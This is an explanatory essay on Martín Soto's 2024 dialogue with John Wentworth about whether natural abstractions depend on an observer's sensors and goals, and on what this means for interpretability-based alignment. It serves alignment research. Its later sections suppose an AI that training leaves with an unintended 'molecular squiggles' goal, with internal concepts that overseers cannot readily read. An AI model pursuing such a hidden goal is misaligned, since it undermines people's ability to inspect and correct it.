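# Martín Soto's objection that natural abstractions depend on the observer, and John Wentworth's reply

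## The natural abstraction hypothesis and why the dialogue questions it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is John Wentworth's conjecture that the physical world can be summarised briefly and well, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use roughly the same summaries as their concepts. Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If the hypothesis is right, an advanced AI would probably work with concepts that people can recognise, and researchers could look for those concepts inside it. In February 2024 Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, published a short dialogue with Wentworth in which Soto argued that natural abstractions depend on what the observer can sense and perhaps on what it wants to predict or control. An observer here is any system that senses, models and acts on the world, whether a person, an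 animal or an AI.

### Summarising a gas

An abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and drops the rest. Soto and Wentworth use a gas as their example. Its microstate, the complete state of the gas at one moment, consists of the position and velocity of every particle. Position and velocity take three numbers each, so describing the microstate of a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ particles, takes more than 10²⁴ numbers. An engineer who wants to know whether the container will hold needs only the pressure, volume and temperature.

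A huge number of microstates share the same pressure, so we can group all possible microstates by pressure. Each group is a macrostate, and the set of groups is a macrostate partition. Grouping by temperature gives a different partition. So does any other rule that puts each microstate into exactly one group, even an arbitrary one, such as whether the number of particles in the left half of the container is odd or even. There are far more possible partitions than any mind could track, and the hypothesis is about which ones minds end up tracking.

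Pressure differs from the odd-or-even rule in how much it helps with prediction. The relevant notion is a summary statistic, a quantity that carries all the information one set of data holds about another. (Textbooks call it a sufficient statistic.) Write X for the data, Y for whatever one wants to predict, and f(X) for the summary. Then f(X) is a summary statistic when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that someone who knows only the summary assigns the same probabilities to Y as someone who knows every detail of X. The full data always pass this test, which makes the shortest summary that passes it the interesting one. In real systems the equality usually holds only approximately. Note that Y appears in the definition: a quantity summarises data with respect to something one wants to predict.

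### The hypothesis and its parts

Wentworth stated the hypothesis in three parts when Daniel Filan interviewed him for episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). The first is that the world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different kinds of agents will converge under selection pressure, including natural selection and the training of a neural network. The second, which he called "an obvious next guess", is that these are mostly the abstractions humans use. The third, which his mathematics addresses, is that natural abstractions mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance.

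The reason for that last part is physical. Things interact directly only with their neighbours, so any influence on something far away passes through many intermediate stages, and noise at each stage destroys most of the detail. According to Wentworth's "telephone theorem", in the limit of long distances, the only information that stays relevant is information that every stage conserves almost perfectly. For example, when a mouse runs from a cat, the movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could ever predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal.

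The mouse example comes from *Natural Abstractions* by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), a long review of Wentworth's work that they checked with him in person. They concede at the outset that an abstraction's usefulness depends on what one needs to predict. They argue that abstractions converge because most minds need to predict similar things, since so little else about distant objects can be predicted. Soto's question challenges this step in the argument.

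Filan had already raised a similar concern. He imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Which information is "relevant far away" then seems to depend on where one stands. Wentworth accepted that different directions can give different abstractions, but he treated each abstraction as a feature of some part of the world. On his account, the episode is a feature of one particular cone of air, much as rotation speed is a feature of a gear. Filan also asked how many minds, and of what kind, the hypothesis covers. Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address this and that he was mostly not talking about agents explicitly. So in 2022 the formal work described information in the environment, and the idea that minds converge on that information was a further guess.

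Chan and colleagues distinguish a claim about minds from a claim about mathematics. Their universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundant or conserved information describe natural abstractions well. Information is redundant when one can recover it from many separate parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to estimate its rotation speed, but a distant patch is not enough to determine the velocity of a particular atom. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Minds might converge on concepts that these functions don't describe well, or the functions might pick out a definite body of information that different minds divide into different concepts.

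Two parts of the universality hypothesis matter most for the dispute with Soto. The first is that most minds learn subsets of a single common set of abstractions. One mind looking at the gear may track its angle and speed while another tracks its mass and temperature, but neither will track the thermal motion of a particular atom. Observers can therefore differ a good deal. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, though they would quickly form one if they saw some. Wentworth has also acknowledged that an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably lack the concept of a tree, just like an alien that had never observed the Earth. The claim rules out only a mind that relies on abstractions from outside the common set.

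The other part is that the common set is roughly discrete. Chan and colleagues again use the gear, with rotational velocity ω and temperature T. A mind could in principle track only the mixture aω + bT, and not either quantity separately. Varying a and b smoothly gives a continuous family of mixtures, each of which keeps slightly different information. According to the discreteness claim, most minds use ω and T and hardly any use the mixtures. If concepts are well separated in this way, a rough indication is enough to pick one out, and an AI that has anything close to the human concept of a tree has that same concept. If concepts instead vary continuously, a person and an AI could each have a tree-like concept and mean subtly different things by it.

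The review adds the caveat that slightly different abstractions will sometimes suit different systems best, "depending on their values and environment". The discreteness claim is that these differences are too small to blur one concept into the next. The hypothesis therefore already allowed for some dependence on goals before Soto raised it, though its supporters expected the effect to be minor.

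The universality hypothesis has two remaining subclaims. The first is that general-purpose minds can in principle learn any of the natural abstractions, which matters for Wentworth's reply to Soto. The second is that humans and machine-learning models are both among the minds that use these abstractions.

By the time of the dialogue, Chan and colleagues had found that no theorem established any version of universality and that none showed discreteness. The mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information as one block and did not divide it into separate concepts. It also needed someone to choose the variables first, and that choice can affect whether there is any redundancy. Suppose we know only that the positions of two particles on a line are both positive or both negative. Each position then carries information about the other, so the pair contains redundancy. If we instead describe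 the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and Chan and colleagues saw no settled way to decide which is right. They still thought that intuition and examples gave substantial evidence for many of the key claims, but they objected to treating the theorems as that evidence.

One of Wentworth's favourite examples is how children learn words. In the AXRP interview, he estimates that learning the concept "apple" by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled examples, because there are so many ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple". Babies need only one or two examples, so they must start with a strong sense of what kinds of thing a word could stand for, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from. The argument shows that human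 learners share a very narrow set of candidate concepts, but it is much weaker evidence about other minds, because human babies also share a brain design and an evolutionary history. Chan and colleagues make the same reservation about psychological evidence in general.

### What alignment stands to gain

People care about trees, windows and other people but, as Wentworth remarked to Filan, not about fluctuations in quantum fields. Anyone specifying a goal for an AI therefore has to use abstractions, and it would help greatly if the AI already had the right ones.

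In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree, so nobody could use it to give an instruction about trees. In some trained neural networks, by contrast, researchers have found that "tree" corresponds to the activity of a single neuron, or to a direction in the combined activity of a few. Wentworth argues that this happens because a system with limited capacity cannot pass around all the low-level detail and has to work with summaries, and that "tree" is one of the natural ones. If the same is true of most of what people care about, researchers could find those concepts in an AI and use them to give it instructions.

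In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he proposed doing this by "retargeting the search". Researchers would first find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at. They would then find the internal process that searches for ways to reach the AI's goals, and rewire it to aim at that concept. This would remove the problem of inner alignment, the risk that training leaves an AI with a goal other than the one its trainers intended. It would not help anyone choose a good target, and Wentworth did not consider the scheme robust enough for a superintelligence. He expected that researchers would often have to build the target out of the AI's concepts, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

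The scheme assumes that natural abstractions exist and that the AI contains a general search process that one can redirect. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted the assumption about search. The dialogue with Soto concerns the assumption about abstractions. Wentworth thought the stakes there were high, since a failure of the hypothesis could "easily sink interpretability altogether" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks). In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), published about six weeks before the dialogue, his favoured path to aligned AI was still to look among the AI's internal concepts for a good target and then retarget the search.

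In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning an internal representation about as easy to use as the one for trees. Callum McDougall repeated the figure in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the evidence for and against the idea, and Wentworth corrected him in a comment. He wrote that the 70% was for the hypothesis together with the claim that the inputs to human values, the "things humans care about", are natural abstractions. By then he would have given this combined claim at least 85%. He was less sure whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ between cultures.

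McDougall gave the example of liberty. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to trade for other goods, but they need some shared concept of liberty to disagree at all. The 85% applies to shared concepts like this one, not to how people weigh them. The correction also doesn't quite match the 2020 essay, which refers to human values themselves, so the two figures don't clearly show a rise in confidence about a single proposition. Neither figure is a probability that AI will turn out well. In the 2020 essay, Wentworth put the chance of AI ending up aligned by default at about 10%.

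### The dialogue

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) was published on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, on 12 February 2024. It is an edited conversation between Soto and Wentworth, followed by Soto's own afterthoughts. In these he calls the dependence on the observer philosophically important, and says that most people who think about natural abstractions do not have it in mind and that he had not seen Wentworth address it. A footnote says that a similar idea may have been circulating at a workshop on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), "possibly voiced by Sam Eisenstat", and that it had come up for Soto more recently while he was thinking about why generalisation works in our universe.

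The title refers to observers in general, but the conversation starts with goals and turns to sensors only later. Soto begins by asking whether anyone has written up how natural abstractions depend on one's goals. He suggests that pressure is a useful abstraction for people because they are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about such patterns, but that it would not be useful for someone who cared about the exact position of one particular particle. Wentworth answers that no such write-up exists, and that pressure would be natural even for that person.

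## How sensors and goals enter the description of a gas

In the dialogue with Soto, Wentworth argued that pressure, volume and temperature are a summary statistic even for someone who measures a gas now and cares only about where one particular particle will be later. To a very good approximation, the three quantities capture all the information that the gas's earlier state gives about its later state, as long as the two moments are not too close together. This covers the particle's position, which is one component of the later state.

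If the three summary quantities f(X) predict the complete later state Y as well as the earlier measurements X do, they also predict the one particle's later position Y₁ as well as X does. The first condition is P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). For any given place, we can add up the probabilities of all the later states that put the particle there, which gives P(Y₁ | X) = P(Y₁ | f(X)).

A summary can pass this test and still be useless, as in one case Wentworth named. The tenth most significant bit of the particle's position is so fine a detail that no earlier measurement improves on the prior, meaning the probabilities the observer held before measuring. The "empty set" is then a summary statistic, and the observer needs no abstractions. The problem seems to extend beyond such fine details. Once a gas has mixed, any given particle is about equally likely to be anywhere in the container, so an observer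 who already knows the container's shape and size learns almost nothing about the particle's position from the pressure or temperature, even about which half it is in.

Soto objected on similar grounds. He argued that the partition by pressure and the partition by a given particle's position look orthogonal. Every particle contributes to the pressure in the same way, so learning the pressure gives no information about that particle's position, apart from small effects such as high pressure making it less likely that all the particles are near the centre. Tracking the pressure therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know the position. Soto concluded that pressure is a summary statistic for some variables but not others.

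Both are right, because they are partly using different tests. For a mixed gas in a known container,

P(Y₁ | X) = P(Y₁ | f(X)) = P(Y₁).

Wentworth claims the equality on the left, that the summary loses nothing the measurements contained, while Soto claims the one on the right, that the summary does no better than the prior. The shortest sufficient summary does change with the target, from three quantities for the whole later state to none for the one particle. Soto's case is even stronger if the observer wants to know where the particle is now. The present microstate includes the particle's position and the pressure does not, so pressure fails Wentworth's test too. But this matters only to an observer who could see the microstate, which Wentworth addressed next.

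### What finer sensors buy

"Roughly speaking, you don't get to pick which macrostates to track," Wentworth replied. An observer can only tell apart microstates that its measurements distinguish. For a gas, he argued, the limited precision of those measurements already restricts the observer to pressure, volume and temperature, and its only choice is whether to discard even more. Because the gas is chaotic, tiny differences in its earlier state grow until they dominate the later one, so predicting a single particle any better would take extremely precise measurements.

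Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each collision multiplies the error in a particle's course by ten, and that prediction fails once the error is as large as the quantity itself. With an initial error of one part in 10¹², prediction fails after about 12 collisions. Sensors a trillion times finer would reduce the initial error to one part in 10²⁴, and prediction would fail after about 24 collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so the 12 extra collisions extend the prediction by a few billionths of a second.

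Simple geometry produces this growth. *A primer on chaos* works it out for a line of billiard balls with radius R and spacing L. If the first ball's direction is off by a small angle Δθ, it hits the next ball off-centre by about LΔθ, and the second ball leaves with an angular error of about (L/2R)Δθ. Each further collision multiplies the error by L/2R. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* does a similar calculation with realistic pinball table sizes and finds that uncertainty grows at least fivefold per bounce. At that rate, an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, exceeds two centimetres after 12 bounces.

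Conserved quantities such as the total energy don't degrade in this way. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* extends the argument to a superintelligence, which would make the same predictions as a human scientist if colliding balls are a good model of a gas. Both would track the conserved quantities and otherwise spread their probabilities as evenly as those quantities allow. Any other large-scale prediction depends on lower and lower-order digits of the initial state as time passes.

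An observer's description of a gas does depend on its sensors, but better sensors help very little except over extremely short times. This may not generalise, because a gas is a favourable case for natural abstractions. A commenter on Soto's dialogue similarly objected that a gas has only one useful set of abstractions and no intermediate levels, so almost any goal leads an observer to use that set, whereas a realistic system may have a huge number of equally valid abstractions at many levels of detail. The chaos argument also works only where fine detail gets scrambled quickly. A strand of DNA or a hard disk preserves fine detail for years, and an observer with sensors good enough to read it gains a great deal.

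### What Wentworth conceded

Soto then restated the position in terms of the set S of macrostate partitions that an observer's sensory receptors let it track. The observer can choose only which information from S to throw out so that it can model its environment reasonably well with limited computing power. Pressure, volume and temperature count as a natural abstraction because they contain almost all the information in S. An observer with different receptors would have a different S, "and so possibly different summary stats". One that wants to track something it cannot deduce from S is "just screwed". Soto added that this should be rare in evolved creatures, since machinery for pursuing a goal would be useless to a creature that could not detect what the goal was about. When Soto asked whether he disagreed with any of this, Wentworth answered, "Yup, that all sounds right."

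Wentworth was agreeing to two claims, the first better supported than the second. The first is sensor-dependence, the claim that an observer's concepts vary with what it can sense. This follows directly from the definition, because the summary is a summary of S. The second is goal-dependence, the claim that concepts vary with what the observer wants to predict or control. Soto put this claim in a parenthesis with a "possibly". It holds if a natural abstraction is defined as a summary of S for one chosen variable, but not if it is defined as a summary of the whole of S, so Wentworth accepted it only under the first definition.

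If the observations stay fixed, a goal can only shorten the summary, because anyone who has a sufficient summary for everything can compute from it a sufficient summary for any particular target. New sensors can add distinctions that no earlier summary contained. Dependence on goals therefore seems milder than dependence on sensors, though the shorter summary isn't always a selection from the longer list. Someone who only wants to know how much gas is in a container needs the ratio PV/T and can forget the three separate values. That ratio corresponds to a familiar concept, but another goal might require an unfamiliar combination of variables, and the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only if such cases are uncommon.

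The idea that macrostates depend partly on the observer is older than the dialogue. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper they began in 2000, Shalizi and Moore asked whether the macrostates of thermodynamics are objective or reflect our ignorance. They answered that both are true, because macrostates depend on what we can observe and on how the system evolves. They define the macrostates as the unique maximal partition that is consistent with our observations and obeys a Markov process, meaning that the current macrostate alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. One finds this partition by starting with a given set of observables and refining until the Markov condition holds. The result is provably the best statistical predictor of those observables.

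Soto's companion essay, *Why does generalization work?* (2024), takes the dependence a step further. Soto argues that pressure is useful for tracking whether a person in a room will survive only because we already care about the person's survival, and that nobody could show that pressure matters by looking at the microstates alone. People can easily track pressure, and pressure can easily kill them, because bodies and pressure are both large-scale patterns and share a lot of information. A reader replied under the dialogue that some features of the world have unusually wide effects, so almost any mind trying to model it would arrive at the concept of pressure. Soto answered that you can always construct just as many partitions that depend on any other feature.

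That answer seems too quick, because it gives equal weight to partitions that no observer could use. As a commenter on *Why does generalization work?* pointed out, an observer has to be a pattern that persists through time, which limits the partitions available to it. The chaos argument also supports this, since conserved quantities persist whatever sensors anyone has. Soto accepts that the world constrains our concepts but says that convergence needs further argument. In the comments he described, but didn't construct, a toy model that would make his case concrete. Its microstates would sustain two sets of lasting macrostates that are mostly independent of each other, so observers made of one kind of pattern could hardly learn about the other.

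### A theorem for observers who share observations

Wentworth and David Lorell later posed the question more precisely in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains latent variables, quantities the observer does not see directly but uses to explain what it does see. Their theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

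It makes two assumptions. One is agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. The other is mediation, which means that each observer's latent Λ accounts for everything the two variables share. Once we know Λ, they are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A natural latent also satisfies a redundancy condition: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In the approximate version,

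H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i,

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ. Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, chaos makes the two states approximately independent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturality is enough because Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so all the information the two variables share has to pass through it. Alice can read her latent off either variable alone, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. Naturality is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between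 X₁ and X₂. For the guarantee to hold in that case, X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The first batch's median is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. In general, a mediating latent determines a redundant one to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy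 error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So the bias almost completely determines the median, but the median doesn't determine the bias, because many different biases are compatible with a median of heads.

The theorem deals with Soto's point by placing the observer's influence in the assumptions. Alice and Bob don't need identical sensors. They need two variables about which they make the same predictions, and they can disagree about everything else. Goals matter because of mediation, since an observer with no interest in how X₁ and X₂ are related may never form a latent that explains the relation. An observer can also have the concept without being able to measure the quantity. In a comment on the dialogue, Wentworth gave the example of a tree species' genome. People could work out that something must carry the information that makes the trees so similar long before anyone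 could read the sequence. (Soto's name for the larger set of partitions that an observer can track with instruments and inference is S′.)

The dialogue hardly discusses priors, which enter through the assumption of equal predictions. Carol starts with a uniform prior, so she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she were almost certain that the coin was fair, the medians of the two batches would be close to independent coin tosses, and the redundancy would mostly disappear. Two people with different priors could therefore watch the same coin and disagree about whether the batches shared any information.

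Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, because that choice can create or remove redundancy, as it did for the two particles on a line.

### Limits of the guarantee

Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two variables are independent given that common value. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. A constant latent explains none of the agreement. If the latent is X₁ itself, someone who sees only X₂ still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. Neither latent is close to natural, even though the two bits are strongly related. In practice, the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

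The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but small disagreements in prediction are a more serious problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describe a channel that carries a million bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but one observer's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and the other's is empty.

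These observers differ only in their priors over two hypotheses, and seeing about 60 bits come through correctly would change the second observer's mind. One commenter doubted that slightly different training data would produce a gap like this between real systems. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* includes a partial fix, a way of constructing natural latents that carries over between similar distributions, but the error bound grows with the number of variables, and the two researchers call it mediocre.

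They also had to withdraw a related proof about "stochastic" natural latents, which satisfy a weaker form of redundancy. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the 2025 post containing the proof, gave an example that Wentworth endorsed. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, your skin gives you almost no further information about the temperature, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The proof was meant to show that whenever such a latent exists, there is also one that either observation alone nearly determines, such as whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

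Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were trying to improve the proof's error bound when, after about 20 hours of work, they found a fatal flaw in one step, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The translation theorem doesn't use the flawed result, so it still stands, but the withdrawal raised doubt about how many cases the theorem covers.

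The result now has a valid proof. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, used AI models to produce one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The withdrawn proof had given a factor of 9. Commenters have since lowered the new factor to 698 and then to 96, and one has extended the result to any number of observables. Even at 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is not much use if the latent has just two possible values. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2.

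### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, whom Soto's footnote mentions as a possible earlier source of the observer-dependence point, published a theory of concepts called condensation in 2025. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags match any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text in total as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, the equations can go in a separate notebook tagged for both, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. The notebooks correspond to latent variables, and the answers to what Eisenstat calls the "given variables".

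Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same given variables, called condensations, must approximately correspond. The result covers a whole system of concepts that apply at different scales, not just a single natural latent. But good condensations don't always exist, even approximately, and the correspondence can be loose. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, writes that concepts match one to one only when they are well separated. Otherwise, a small set of one observer's concepts determines each of the other's. He doubts that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, will meet his strictest conditions. In such a scene, the shape of a tree and the shape of a branch may be too close in scale to separate cleanly. That is awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because "tree" is a standard example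 of a concept that different minds should share.

Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests one universally correct way to represent things. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this view, since it also gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct. But the theorem holds only relative to the given variables. Eisenstat avoided calling these "observable variables" because, in Demski's words, "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them". Demski prefers to think of them as questions that interest us. On that reading, an observer's interests help decide which variables the theorem starts from, and the theorem may not apply to two observers with different questions.

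## Whether general capability makes different observers' concepts converge

Once Wentworth had agreed that natural abstractions depend on the observer, Soto asked why this didn't worry him, given that his plan was to find readable concepts inside an AI and retarget its search at them. Dependence on sensors seemed manageable to Soto, since developers can train an AI on the large-scale tasks that people care about, but goals are harder to control. Suppose training leaves an AI with an unintended goal involving "molecular squiggles", some arbitrary pattern at the scale of molecules. By the time anyone looks inside, some of the AI's concepts will have changed to track that pattern, and people may not understand them.

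One remedy is to examine the AI's concepts throughout training and catch the change as it begins. Soto pointed out that if concepts depend strongly enough on goals, this might take "a trillion checks", though he thought that unlikely. He also suggested that an AI whose concepts come from ordinary human-scale tasks might never form a very alien goal, or might form one, perform badly because it lacks the concepts to pursue it, and lose the goal in the next steps of training. Either would be an argument for alignment by default. The second seems weaker, because training corrects poor performance on the training tasks, and an AI could do those well while being bad at making squiggles. Soto guessed that Wentworth expected concepts to depend on goals too much for alignment by default, but not so much that researchers who knew what to look for would need a trillion checks.

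### Goals that arrive late

Wentworth's short answer was that "some goals incentivize general intelligence", which rewards tracking many abstractions. His longer answer starts with a game whose players learn the win condition only near the end. Until then they can't aim directly at winning, but they can gather resources, collect information and build tools that would help under most win conditions. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals benefit from many of the same means. The players need many concepts, because any of them might matter, and they need to be able to form new ones quickly once they learn the win condition.

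Wentworth was talking about proximate goals, the ones an agent is working on at a given moment, so the game can still be relevant to an AI that knows from the start that its final goal is molecular squiggles. If it needs money, chips and electricity to make them, it can't know in advance what obstacles it will meet.

Wentworth then claimed that people are general in this sense. The world is big, so there are many natural abstractions people don't track, but he thought there were "basically" none they couldn't pick up if they needed to. He counted concepts about molecular squiggles among those they could learn. He expected any AI that is both dangerous and highly useful to have the same ability, and probably to track the most broadly relevant abstractions already, including most general properties of humans. On this view, an AI that had squiggle concepts would still have the concepts researchers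 need for a good target. The reply covers only general agents, so a narrow system could still lack those concepts.

The late win condition comes from Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem. It repairs a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who concluded that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Conant and Ashby's "model" is only a deterministic rule for choosing actions, so a rule that picks the same action in every state would qualify.

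Wentworth's version adds a delay. An agent sees some data X about a part of the world W and has to compress them into a memory M. Later it sees Y, which determines the game it is playing, and it must act on M and Y alone. Assume that the agent plays optimally and that M holds no more information than this requires. Assume also that the possible games are varied enough: whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about W, at least one game calls for different play. Then M is equivalent to

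P(W | X),

the probabilities that the data support, in some encoding. If the memory merged two different beliefs, the agent would play some game worse than it could. If it separated data that support the same belief, it would be storing a useless distinction.

For example, suppose a player sees a card, writes a note about its suit, and later has to bet using only the note. If the bet is always on the colour, the note needs one bit. If the player doesn't know whether the bet will be on the colour or on whether the suit is major (spades and hearts) or minor (diamonds and clubs), the note needs two bits, enough to identify the suit. But the theorem doesn't determine how the note encodes the suit. One player could write down the colour and whether the suit is major, while another writes down the colour and whether the suit is pointed (spades and diamonds) or rounded (hearts and clubs). Both notes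 identify the suit, so they carry the same information, but the players are using different concepts.

The theorem therefore supports the claim that late goals make agents store the same information, but not that the agents divide it up in the same way. Wentworth was aware of this and described the theorem as a side project to his main question of when an agent's model mirrors the system's structure as well as its input–output behaviour.

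### From S to S′

Soto restated the reply in terms of S, the set of partitions that an observer can sense directly. Human eyes don't see infrared, so differences in infrared radiation are not in the S of human vision, but people can build thermal cameras to detect them. If the same simple laws govern all the partitions, an observer can use the ones it senses to form correct hypotheses about the others, and then track the others almost as easily as if it sensed them directly. This expands S into a larger set, S′.

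Two agents that have got this far will both keep expanding S′, because extra partitions sometimes turn out to matter. For example, a person's survival might depend on the position of one electron, which would give anyone who cares about the person a reason to care about the electron. The peculiarities that came from each agent's original senses and goals would "dissolve into more general all-purpose mechanisms", and the agents would end up with a similar S′. The route an agent took might still affect where it ended up, but on this account the effect should be small. The human S′ would then be enough to understand an AI's concepts, or at least to start from.

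Wentworth answered "Yep!" Soto called the expectation reasonable but said he would eventually like "more quantitative arguments". Even with the same S′, two agents could have different concepts, because they could rely on different parts of it from day to day.

### What competence requires an agent to know

Quantitative arguments of roughly this kind have appeared since. Richens and colleagues consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n subgoals, and for every goal up to that depth the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then work out P with an error of at most

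√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent bets in which it must choose at the outset between two goals, that the transition happens at most k times in n attempts or that it happens more than k times. A good agent switches goals when k is near nP, so the switching point reveals P. If P is ½ and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The same researchers prove that an agent can pursue goals only one step ahead optimally without its choices revealing anything about P. This fits Wentworth's emphasis on goals that reward preparation.

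They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. It also shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

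These results tightly constrain what a capable agent must know, but barely constrain its concepts. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m available actions, but makes no claim about the form in which an agent holds that information. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also starts from a fixed list of states. Two competent agents must agree on how often one state leads to another, but Soto asked whether they would sort the world into the same states to begin with.

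Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to that question by asking which situations an agent's memory has to tell apart. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets, and the right one succeeds 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. If it picks the wrong bet with probability w, its success rate falls short of the best possible by a fraction 0.75w, so an agent within 3% of the best picks wrongly at most 4% of the time. When two histories call for opposite bets, an agent this good has to remember which one happened. Under some further assumptions, including that neither agent stores more than it needs, Nayebi concludes that any two agents whose shortfall goes to zero must divide situations into the same decision-relevant groups, though they may label the groups differently.

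That is a convergence result about partitions, and the closest yet to the argument Soto wanted. But it applies to agents that do well on the same family of tasks, and Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions "that are never tested by the goals". Wentworth's argument requires agents with very different final goals to face much the same tests. Instrumental convergence makes that plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

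### Finding a concept inside another mind

A commenter on the dialogue argued that Wentworth had conflated two abilities. A general intelligence can form a concept when its own observations contain the relevant regularity, but that doesn't mean it can work out what a representation inside another agent stands for. The concept may depend on many others that the observer lacks. The observer also doesn't know which goal shaped the concept, and the range of possible goals is vast. The commenter added that two agents able to learn the same abstractions won't learn them unless they pursue the same intermediate goals.

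Final goals may also need concepts of their own. The commenter doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. A kosher land animal must chew the cud and have split hooves, and anyone told this rule can learn it in a minute from ordinary concepts. Someone who saw only which animals a family ate, and didn't know there was a rule, might take far longer. The commenter expected an AI to learn concepts like this if it needed to predict people. People could find it much harder to understand the concepts behind an AI's own final goal, since the AI may have no reason to explain them.

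The objection seems right about reading an unknown goal. Wentworth claimed only that he could probably understand a squiggle concept "once I pay attention to it", and the hard part is finding what to pay attention to. Even Wentworth and Lorell's later translation theorem guarantees only that a translation between two observers' latents exists, not that anyone can find it.

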